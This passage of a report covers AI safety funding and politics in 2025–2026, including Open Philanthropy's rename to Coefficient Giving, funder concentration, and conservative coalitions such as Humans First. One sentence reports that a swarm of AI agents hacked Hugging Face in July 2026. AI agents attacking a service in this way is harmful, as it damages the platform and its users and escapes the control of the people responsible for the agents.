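Naina Bajekal joined Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2024 as its first director of communications and began to review how it presented itself. She recalls in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that staff weren't sure whether the website, or even the name, still suited the organisation. Many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organisation, which had been nearly true for most of Open Philanthropy's history.

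In February 2025, the leadership team debated whether to keep the name and improve the website or rebrand completely. It decided to explore both options and to change the name only if it found one it loved. A naming agency then suggested "Coefficient Giving". In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it, and Open Philanthropy hoped to multiply the effect of its donors' money. The name also combined "co", for collaboration, with "efficient".

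Bajekal's main reason for the new name is that the organisation was working more with other donors. Some journalists had also mistaken Open Philanthropy for part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees had mistaken it for the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network. The word "open" had become awkward too, because in 2014 it had referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency that became harder to sustain as the organisation grew. Staff then published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote frankly about the possible drawbacks of new hires.

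### Outside readings of the change

The official account does not mention effective altruism or any political attack. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles donors and advocacy groups, interpreted the new name as a way to separate Coefficient from its older grantmaking partnership with Good Ventures. It also pointed out that the announcement left out Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024. But Coefficient said it planned to expand the partnership, which is hard to reconcile with a separation, and InfluenceWatch itself noted that Good Ventures still made all its grants through Coefficient.

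Alternatively, the organisation may have wanted to escape its reputation. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), a September 2026 interview, Berger said that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits". But he also said that the movement's goal was still central to Coefficient's work. The old name did not contain the words "effective altruism", and on the day of the change staff told the movement's members that the relationship would stay the same and Coefficient would go on funding the Centre for Effective Altruism.

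There is no direct evidence that political pressure caused the name change, and the timing is inconclusive. The review began after the Politico investigation and the OpenAI crisis but before Trump's election, and the leadership meeting took place within weeks of his return to office. An organisation trying to attract donors from outside the movement would also want a name without old associations, so either the stated reason or the suspected one could have led to the same decision.

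### From programmes to funds

Along with changing its name, Coefficient turned its programmes from internal departments into funds that outside donors could join. A donor can now support work on AI or lead poisoning without contributing to anything else. This gives donors some influence over how Coefficient divides its money between causes, and the staff accepted that the split might differ from the one they thought best.

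Coefficient also offers donors a "menu" of grants to choose from, research sessions on a subject and help with legal checks. The advice is free, and Coefficient Giving (2025) invited enquiries from people who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year. The team that works with these donors grew from two people to ten during 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In the letter, Berger also credited the new name with helping to expand this work, but he gave no figures for the effect of the name alone.

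Two earlier funds, neither of them about AI safety, served as models. The Lead Exposure Action Fund began in 2024, after a donor who had independently decided to work on lead poisoning suggested pooling money. Twelve partners committed more than $125 million to a field that had previously received only $10–15 million a year from philanthropy. The Abundance and Growth Fund followed in 2025, with $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

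### What outsiders can see

Each fund now has its own page, with featured grants and a list of contributors who agree to be named. These pages replaced a single database of grants, which had made it easier to check claims about the whole organisation, as Habryka tried to do in 2024 when he searched its grants for conservative recipients.

Outsiders can still count many grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a grantmaking platform, found 232 for 2025 under the two funds most relevant to AI safety, worth $409 million. But by 1 November 2026 the listings left out three large commitments:

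- $160 million to an organisation called Resolution
- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up

These commitments total at least $240 million, about the same as all the 2026 grants then listed under the main AI fund. Coefficient had announced them elsewhere, but anyone who relied on the listings would have seriously underestimated its AI spending.

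The naming rule may matter more for policy work. When Good Ventures paid for nearly everything, a congressional office could easily find out whose money supported a fellowship or a think tank. If a fund has several contributors and some stay anonymous, the office can identify the adviser but not all the donors. Coefficient is a limited liability company with affiliated nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Unlike a private foundation, such a company does not have to publish an annual return, so the public relies more on voluntary disclosure.

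Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thinks that large donors owe the public more than this. In a July 2026 debate with Berger, published in the magazine Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he argued that big philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, and that any such power deserves scrutiny. He also objected that donors receive tax subsidies and legal protection with little accountability in return. Berger answered that a large gift is an extension of ordinary personal giving, and that Reich's demand for public justification left too little room for individual freedom. He added that philanthropy can help people whom elections leave out, such as foreigners who need a malaria vaccine. That is a good defence of giving to unpopular causes, but a weaker defence of giving anonymously to influence American law, because voters have a stake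 in knowing who is paying.

### Money from other donors

Coefficient has given approximate totals for the money it directs from donors other than Good Ventures:

| Year | All giving | From other donors | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $670M (implied) | Over $100M | About 15% |
| 2025 | Over $1bn | Over $200M | About 20% |
| 2026 | On track for $2bn | No total yet | Unknown |

The 2024 total follows from Berger's statement that giving grew by more than 50% in 2025. These figures are rough, but they imply that Good Ventures' contribution rose from about $570 million to $800 million, an increase more than twice that of all the other donors combined. In 2026 the others would have to give $400 million to keep their share at 20%. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that more donors were "joining all the time", but she gave no number for the year.

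In the 2024 argument about Good Ventures' dominance, Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Based on these totals, its share that year looks closer to 85%, unless most of the other donors would have given the same money without Open Philanthropy's advice.

The figures for AI are much weaker. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors gave more than $300 million in the two years before the name change, "mostly" to global health. If "mostly" means more than half, less than about $150 million went to AI, economic growth, farm animals and everything else combined. A copy of the AI fund's page that Longterm Wiki saved on 20 March 2026 lists only one partner, Good Ventures. Other donors may have contributed anonymously or paid grantees directly on Coefficient's advice.

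No outsider can calculate the exact share from this, but it is possible to test some assumptions against the $409 million in listed grants for 2025:

- Muehlhauser had said in 2024 that other donors were giving tens of millions of dollars a year to work on catastrophic risks. If $30 million of the 2025 total came from them, their share was about 7%.
- If AI matched the average for all causes, they gave about $82 million, or 20%.
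- If they spent the entire $150 million on AI in that one year, their share was 37%. This is very unlikely, because it would leave nothing for any other cause outside global health.

The fund's single named partner makes the low end more plausible.

### Other AI safety funders

A grantee can also reduce its dependence on Good Ventures by finding money that does not pass through Coefficient. Manifund estimates how much the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

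| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Over a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
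| Eight others | $62M | $238M | Various |
| Total | $566M | $1.85bn | |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%. The estimate is crude because some money appears in more than one row and Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Still, other funders are clearly growing. Their combined giving would rise from about $157 million to about $850 million, although their 2025 total was slightly less than Coefficient's single commitment to Resolution.

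The OpenAI Foundation accounts for almost half of the fall in Coefficient's share. Without it, Coefficient would provide 62% of the 2026 total. The foundation has no application process for AI safety work and had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, so it is of little use to a policy group looking for a second donor, particularly a group that wants OpenAI regulated.

Moskovitz has also become a major donor to two of the alternatives. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, almost as much as Tallinn did. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking system run by Habryka. Tallinn offered that round $10 million on condition that others matched it. Having a second large donor makes each fund less dependent on one person. Moskovitz's money also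 now reaches the field through more channels, with different people choosing the grants.

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, publishes less information than Coefficient. It reports on its private funds directly to contributors, which lets it support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Open Philanthropy was one of Longview's early supporters.

### What grantees' accounts show

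FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, is one grantee with several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced commitments made during 2025 and said that diverse funding would protect its independence and help it survive changes in donors' priorities. It planned to double its research staff and start a team to advise policymakers.

It named five principal supporters but did not say how much each had promised, so the largest donor's share is unknown. Their money also overlaps:

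- **Coefficient Giving** relies mainly on Good Ventures.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** relied on Tallinn in 2025.
- **Schmidt Sciences** is the foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy.
- **CSET**, the Georgetown research centre, received nearly all of its early funding from Open Philanthropy.
- **The AI Safety Fund** received money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

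FAR.AI has more than one decision-maker to turn to if a funder refuses to renew a grant, but the money from its five supporters does not necessarily come from five independent fortunes.

Policy groups are harder to assess because the public version of an American charity's tax return leaves out its donors' names. Outsiders have to look for gifts to the charity in the returns of the foundations that made them. Those returns show what Good Ventures gave the Horizon Institute in 2023, but not who was behind the donor-advised funds that supplied Horizon's largest gifts in 2024. This makes a before-and-after comparison of the share given by Horizon's largest donor impossible, as it does for any policy group whose donors give through such funds.

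Redwood Research came to rely more on Coefficient, at least in dollars. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, Smith reported, and later made the larger commitment that Manifund found missing from the listings. OpenAI brought Redwood in after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Berger said that safety groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Large grants help such groups grow quickly, but few other donors could replace that money.

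### Similar donors and similar fortunes

Adding donors to a pooled fund mainly protects Coefficient. The fund can continue if one contributor leaves, but a grantee still has to persuade the same staff. Coefficient's custom portfolios help grantees more because each donor makes the final choice. Coefficient offers these portfolios especially in fields that it thinks need a wider range of funders.

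Having several donors can protect a group even when they are like-minded, because they may still disagree about what to fund. When Good Ventures stopped funding research on insects, the Navigation Fund's support allowed Rethink Priorities to continue its programme. Donors who share a selection process offer less protection. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, and both of its funders declined to pay the rest of the grant.

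Wealth from a single industry creates a different risk, because it can disappear quickly, as it did with FTX. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money tied to AI. One commenter thought the loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. But investors could also lose money because of competition or expensive computing contracts while the technology kept improving.

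The next group of donors will probably increase this exposure. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that a year would come to roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Anthropic has since listed. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Reich warned that much of the money could sit in donor-advised funds, since wealthy Americans have usually given away only 1–1.5% a year. Berger expects well under half of it to follow the advice of existing organisations such as his own.

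These gifts would make the field less reliant on Moskovitz but could make its independence from AI companies harder to defend. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value. A group that advises Congress on AI law could then have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price, even if no donor gave it instructions.

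Coefficient has tried to limit its conflicts of interest. In October 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient does not profit from companies its policy grants might affect. The rule does not cover the wealth of the donors Coefficient advises. Astralis, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

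Donors with different concerns would give safety groups another kind of independence. Tuna said most of Coefficient's outside partners were not effective altruists, but their money had gone mainly to health. Humanity AI, a separate coalition of foundations, committed $500 million to reducing AI developers' influence and giving people more control over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit 500 million to curb AI developers influence*. Support from such a coalition would make it harder to portray a safety group as the project of one movement, but the group would first have to persuade foundations with other priorities that catastrophic risks deserved their money.

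A wider range of donors could also make Coefficient more cautious. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that growth and work with more donors would bring a "somewhat appropriate temptation" to avoid risk. He wanted to keep making unusual grants, but each new partner is another person a controversial grant might offend. In 2024 Moskovitz had hoped that more donors would share the burden of such grants, which would require some of them to be willing to take the criticism.

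## Conservative allies and new groups on the right, 2025–2026

From January 2025, safety groups that wanted to influence federal policy had to persuade Republicans, but most had few Republican contacts. The Senate vote against the moratorium that July showed that many conservatives distrusted AI companies for their own reasons. Over the next year, safety groups worked with these conservatives through a left-right coalition and a new protest group, Humans First. Some Republican professionals also set up their own advocacy group. Humans First attracted the most attention, and other conservatives accused it of being a front for effective altruism.

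### The Alliance for Secure AI

Brendan Steinhauser launched the Alliance for Secure AI in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. He had been an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Alliance for Secure AI*, he had also run campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and Representatives Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul, all Texas Republicans.

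The Alliance aimed to inform the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI. In *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional profile in International Business Times, Steinhauser complained that very few people were asking "what we might be giving up along the way". The group's publicity often dealt with familiar worries that readers could share without believing that AI might end humanity. Its communications director criticised the data company Palantir's use of AI in a USA Today column in July 2025, and in March 2026 the group launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job cuts in which AI was cited as a cause.

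Its staff were not all Republicans. The policy director, Riki Parikh, had worked for two Democratic senators, Michael Bennet and Mark Warner.

The Alliance's donors are hard to trace. It appears to be registered as Future Tech Insights Inc., so searching foundations' tax returns for its public name could miss grants to it. Gifts made in 2025 also did not start to appear in those returns until 2026. Steinhauser advised the Center for AI Safety on whom to recruit for Humans First, which shows he had working ties to a safety group but does not show who funded his own group.

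### The New Orleans meeting and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute brought conservatives and progressives together. Thanks to Buterin's donation, it could do so without money from Good Ventures.

The Future of Life Institute hosted a private conference at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026, according to the event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) and the published text of the declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for The Verge, dates the conference to early January, but the institute's dates are almost certainly right because it organised the meeting.

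Nguyen reported that about 90 people came and that none knew who else would be there until they entered the room. Those who spoke to her said that Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them. The institute excluded AI companies because one of its directors had seen corporate interests dominate similar events.

The event page lists about 100 people, including the institute's staff and the contractors who ran the meeting. Only a handful worked for clearly conservative organisations: two from the Heritage Foundation, one from the journal American Affairs and one, Joe Allen, from Steve Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. Far more came from safety groups, unions and progressive organisations. Several religious participants also attended, including a rabbi, a pastor and an official of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The declaration's political breadth therefore comes more from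 the people who signed it later than from those at the meeting.

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. It contains 33 principles, according to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). One would prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Others would protect children from emotional manipulation by chatbots, deny AI systems legal personhood and make some executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. Another says AI should not replace families, friendships and faith communities. According to Nguyen, 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular principle.

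Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the declaration, as did Ralph Nader, the former presidential candidate, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, joined the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America in supporting it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now counts more than 900 people and 313 organisations as supporters.

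Signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles and did not have to support any bill. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added its own statement about collective bargaining and workers' rights. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* noted that the new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

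The institute also used a poll to show that the principles were popular. Of 1,004 likely voters, 80% wanted humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% wanted fast, lightly regulated AI development. The wording made the first choice easy to favour, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the drawbacks of a particular law. In February the institute had begun an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

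Allen told Nguyen he had warned the meeting that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement". By then he was a senior fellow at Humans First, which employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated that month.

### How Humans First began

Allen had spent about five years discussing technology on *War Room*. His main objection was to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome human limits. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published the fullest account of what followed, *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. By May 2025, Allen was already summing up his views as "Humans First". That summer, he says, he began discussing a new organisation with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who ran the Center for AI Safety. He was not convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought their warnings could be the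 basis of a social movement.

Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. The center lent it start-up money, which Humans First was to repay from donations. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the first organisers, appears on the New Orleans list as an employee of the center.

Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group with separate coalitions for the left and right. Ornstein had been an organiser for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left coalition.

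Amy Kremer, another early Tea Party leader and a co-founder of Women for Trump, took charge of the coalition on the right. She had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not take part in the attack. Members of the center had asked Steinhauser and others who could lead conservatives, and he recommended Kremer because she was good at mobilising large numbers of people.

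In March the group held a town hall at a church in Manhattan. By the next day, when Spitfire News published an account by a reporter who attended, the group had hosted nine town halls that month. The audience appeared to lean left. Organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic. Anthropic's inclusion counts against the view of critics who saw the group as serving that company's interests.

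### The relaunch under Amy Kremer

About half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, shared an essay on X that attacked Humans First. He called the group "a censorship power play". The post received over 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Elon Musk shared it with the comment "troubling".

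A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the cross-party version "just wasn't going to work" because the left and right used different language and worked differently. She told Transformer that conservatives would not trust a leader with formal ties to the other side.

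Transformer concluded that the online criticism seemed to have played a significant part in the decision. The timing supports this, and Trump was known to distrust groups friendly with Democrats. But no one in the group has said that the criticism influenced the decision, and Kremer's explanation would make sense without it. The two explanations also overlap, since the essay gave conservatives a new reason to distrust a group with Harris organisers on its staff.

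Humans First lost some of its founders in the split. Allen left because he did not want to belong to a partisan organisation. McCoy also left, after helping to separate the left-wing coalition, which was to become its own group. Kremer's new advisers and staff included several people who had worked for Trump's campaigns or his first administration.

The criticism continued after the rebranding. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, made the accurate and embarrassing point that the group used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. But the article also treated the group's nonpartisan description as a retreat from its "America First" position, when the nonpartisan description had come first.

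On 18 July, Humans First held a day of protest against AI data centres. It had announced rallies in at least 13 places across five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). A few days later, Schmad reported in Fox News' *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (2026) that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats.

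The mixture arose partly because Humans First invited existing local groups to sign up for the protests, and many of those groups cared about one building and had no common politics. At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few of them knew much about Humans First beyond its name, and the local organiser learned that day that Kremer had helped organise the 6 January rally.

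### The letter to Trump

On 15 May 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures. It called for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The letter compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and said "unelected elites" should not experiment on the public without safeguards.

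Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser signed. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that about three dozen of the signatories were church leaders.

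The letter's central demand resembled the licensing that Blumenthal and the Center for AI Policy had sought in 2023, and it went much further than California's SB 53. But the letter argued for it differently, presenting government approval as a way to defend American security, children and workers against technology executives, and as the kind of strong leadership Trump had already shown.

Axios reported that most of the White House still favoured light regulation, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval. But opinion there was already shifting. Sacks had given up his White House role in March, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were reportedly pushing for guardrails, according to an article excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies as *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026). Gizmodo's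 *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* suggests another cause. Anthropic had restricted access to its new Mythos model, and the resulting stir prompted the administration to sign agreements with more companies to review models before release. The letter may have added to pressure that already existed.

### The astroturf charge

Critics called Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign that looks like a citizens' movement but that others have organised or paid for. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the Dossier essay that Sacks shared, makes the most detailed case for this charge. Its author, Jordan Schachtel, was also a policy adviser to the advocacy group Innovation Council Action, according to Transformer.

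Schachtel pointed out that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First and that its website did not name them. He wrote that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that staff of groups aligned with effective altruism had filled the supposedly grassroots movement's early Instagram account. He concluded that effective altruists had built a "censorship vehicle" and recruited conservatives to disguise it.

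Schachtel was right about the group's origins, and its organisers did not deny them. In March they told NBC News and Spitfire News that the center had incubated the group. But the disclosure was incomplete. Kremer said in the summer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer Transformer's question about other funders.

The claim about censorship has less support. The declaration includes a principle protecting freedom of speech, and the letter to Trump mainly concerned weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. The letter did list disinformation among AI's harms, and many conservatives associate warnings about disinformation with attempts to restrict their speech.

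The Center for AI Safety denied that effective altruism was behind the project and wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This was an unusually sharp break with the movement for a group that had received millions of dollars from effective altruism's largest funder.

Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. She told the Washington Examiner, "I don't know who he is." She later said that she was "not for sale" and had first heard of effective altruism a couple of months earlier.

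Her answer is only partly right. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. Humans First may never have received money directly from Moskovitz, but it started with a loan from an organisation he had helped to fund. Kremer's ignorance of the movement is believable because the center approached her through Steinhauser, a fellow Tea Party organiser. Her ignorance also fits Schachtel's claim that conservatives were being asked to support a project whose origins they did not know.

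### What the $5.9 billion counts

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, widened the accusation to the whole field. According to the summary of its report *The $43 Billion Machine*, effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had already "deployed" $5.9 billion and had pledged another $37.8 billion. Buzzetti's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, rounded the first figure to $6 billion and said the groups had spent it supporting "Democrats and left-wing causes". The Washington Examiner described the total as money for shaping the debate about AI.

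The summary's own figures support neither description:

| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants | $3.9bn | 66% |
| Political giving by all the donors | $611M | 10% |
| Remainder, by subtraction | About $1.4bn | 24% |

This breakdown assumes that the $5.9 billion includes the political donations. The largest item is close to the "more than $4 billion" that Coefficient says it has directed to all its causes since 2014, so it almost certainly includes grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which are unrelated to AI and are not gifts to Democrats. The donors in the summary also include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who are better known for supporting Democrats than for funding AI safety.

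The summary also says that 99.8% of the donors' $611 million in political giving went to Democrats, but the press release applies that percentage only to giving by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

The report does give Republican officials reason for a narrower criticism, that groups dependent on Moskovitz's money may not be nonpartisan. It says he made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. It also says the movement hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". But groups of every kind hire lobbyists from the governing party, so the hiring alone does not show that the movement's approach to Republicans was insincere.

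According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and which received $1 million from Trump.

### Grants to conservative groups

There is much less public evidence of payments from safety donors to conservative AI groups than these accusations suggest. Open Philanthropy's known grants to right-leaning American organisations went to the American Conservative Union and the Niskanen Center, for subjects other than AI. Good Ventures loosened its limits on conservative AI work only in October 2025.

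The center's loan to Humans First is the clearest payment to a conservative AI group. A grant database can show what Open Philanthropy gave the center, but not what the center then lent or which of its staff helped set up another group. The center's 2026 tax return might show the loan, but it is not due until 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's work with conservatives is also hard to count as grants. The institute hosted meetings, paid for advertising and employed a theologian to work with religious groups. Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies could benefit from that work without receiving any money from the Future of Life Institute.

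In March 2026, Heritage, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and others formed a coalition to push for tougher AI rules. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that the coalition planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising. The article did not identify the donors, so it does not establish whether the coalition was independent.

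### Religious and populist objections to AI

Even Schachtel accepted that some conservative opposition to AI might be genuine. He wrote that Bannon's and Beck's doubts could come from years of commentary on transhumanism and Silicon Valley's power, seen through a "conservative and biblical lens". He thought the coalition's organisers had "harvested" these beliefs rather than created them.

Allen's history supports this, since he had discussed transhumanism on *War Room* for years before the Center for AI Safety started Humans First with him. He thinks the idea should trouble Christians in particular, because it implies that human invention can supersede God's creation. Toscano made a similar argument when he endorsed the declaration, accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

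Some religious critics would accept AI if it held values they share. Rasley wrote on Conservative HQ, in *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, that he would be much less sceptical of a model whose highest values were the Ten Commandments, the Bible and the American founding documents. Choosing different values would not address the concern of safety researchers who fear losing control of AI, which is whether a model would keep to any values at all.

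The populist objection is about who holds power. In a Washington Times column in April, Kremer (2026) urged Trump's supporters to show "Big AI billionaires" that their movement was not for sale. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reported that she also often said a ham sandwich faced more regulation than AI. DeWeese and Meder argued in *Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer* that opposition to planned data centres came from people living nearby who were worried about their communities and property values, not from radical leftists or China.

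Polls suggest that Republicans needed little persuading. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, itself a safety group, found that 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails, compared with 82% of Democrats.

By October 2026, Humans First was combining its founders' concerns with those of its new members. Its "America First AI Policy" platform included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Several safety groups already wanted to restrict exports of AI chips, but the visa proposal came more from Trump's politics than from those of the safety groups.

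## Campaigns in Republican-led states, 2026

Humans First and its allies wanted Trump to regulate AI at the federal level. Meanwhile, two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, asked Republican state legislators for laws similar to the one they had helped pass in California. Their bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee all failed. In June, two members of Congress proposed national safety rules that would also override many state laws, and prominent safety groups opposed the proposal.

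### Encode AI and the Secure AI Project

Sneha Revanur, now a student at Stanford, founded Encode in 2020 and still leads it. In 2023 she said that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder and a donor to liberal causes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, tax filings for 2024 show $125,000 from Hopelab, part of Omidyar's network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, which is run by two major Democratic donors.

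Encode's *Donate* page lists seven funders, including Heising-Simons, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but gives no amounts and does not mention Omidyar's organisations. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of the leading AI companies, but accepts donations from ordinary employees of those AI companies.

The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its chief executive and co-founder, Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, starting in 2014. He then ran the FTX Future Fund until he and colleagues resigned in November 2022, and later led policy work at the Center for AI Safety. The Washington Examiner's two critical articles about the state campaigns both mentioned his years at Open Philanthropy but not his job at FTX.

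Both groups also received money from Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $516,000 for Encode, more than double the two 2024 gifts combined. The Secure AI Project had already received a $520,000 advance, more than the $383,000 the fund's recommenders eventually thought it should get. The largest recent gifts to either group that outsiders can trace therefore came from Tallinn, an AI safety donor, not from Omidyar or Moskovitz.

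### How the campaigns worked

In all three states, the groups hired lobbyists, and a Republican then introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. In Utah and Tennessee, the groups also appealed directly to voters.

The Utah campaign is the best documented. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, registered as a lobbyist there in October 2025. The group also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House. On 14 January 2026, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican representative running for the state Senate. Five days later Fiefia unveiled his bill, HB 286. Encode and the Secure AI Project commissioned a poll showing that voters supported it, and Encode cited the results in mass text messages that blamed opposition to the bill on "an unelected White House bureaucrat" and urged people to contact their representatives.

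In Nebraska, both groups hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January. They had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). That is about half what the Center for AI Safety spent lobbying Congress in the last quarter of 2023. In Tennessee, they ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they were based in Washington and San Francisco.

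| | Nebraska (LB 1083) | Utah (HB 286) | Tennessee (HB 1898 and SB 2171) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | Early January | From October 2025 | Before the bill's introduction |
| Reported spending | Nearly $50,000 on lobbying | $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign | No figure |
| Bill made public | 15 January | 19 January | 22 January |
| Poll | None reported | January | February |
| Furthest progress | Passed committee 7–0, with a new text | House floor debate, no final vote | Passed the House 94–0 |
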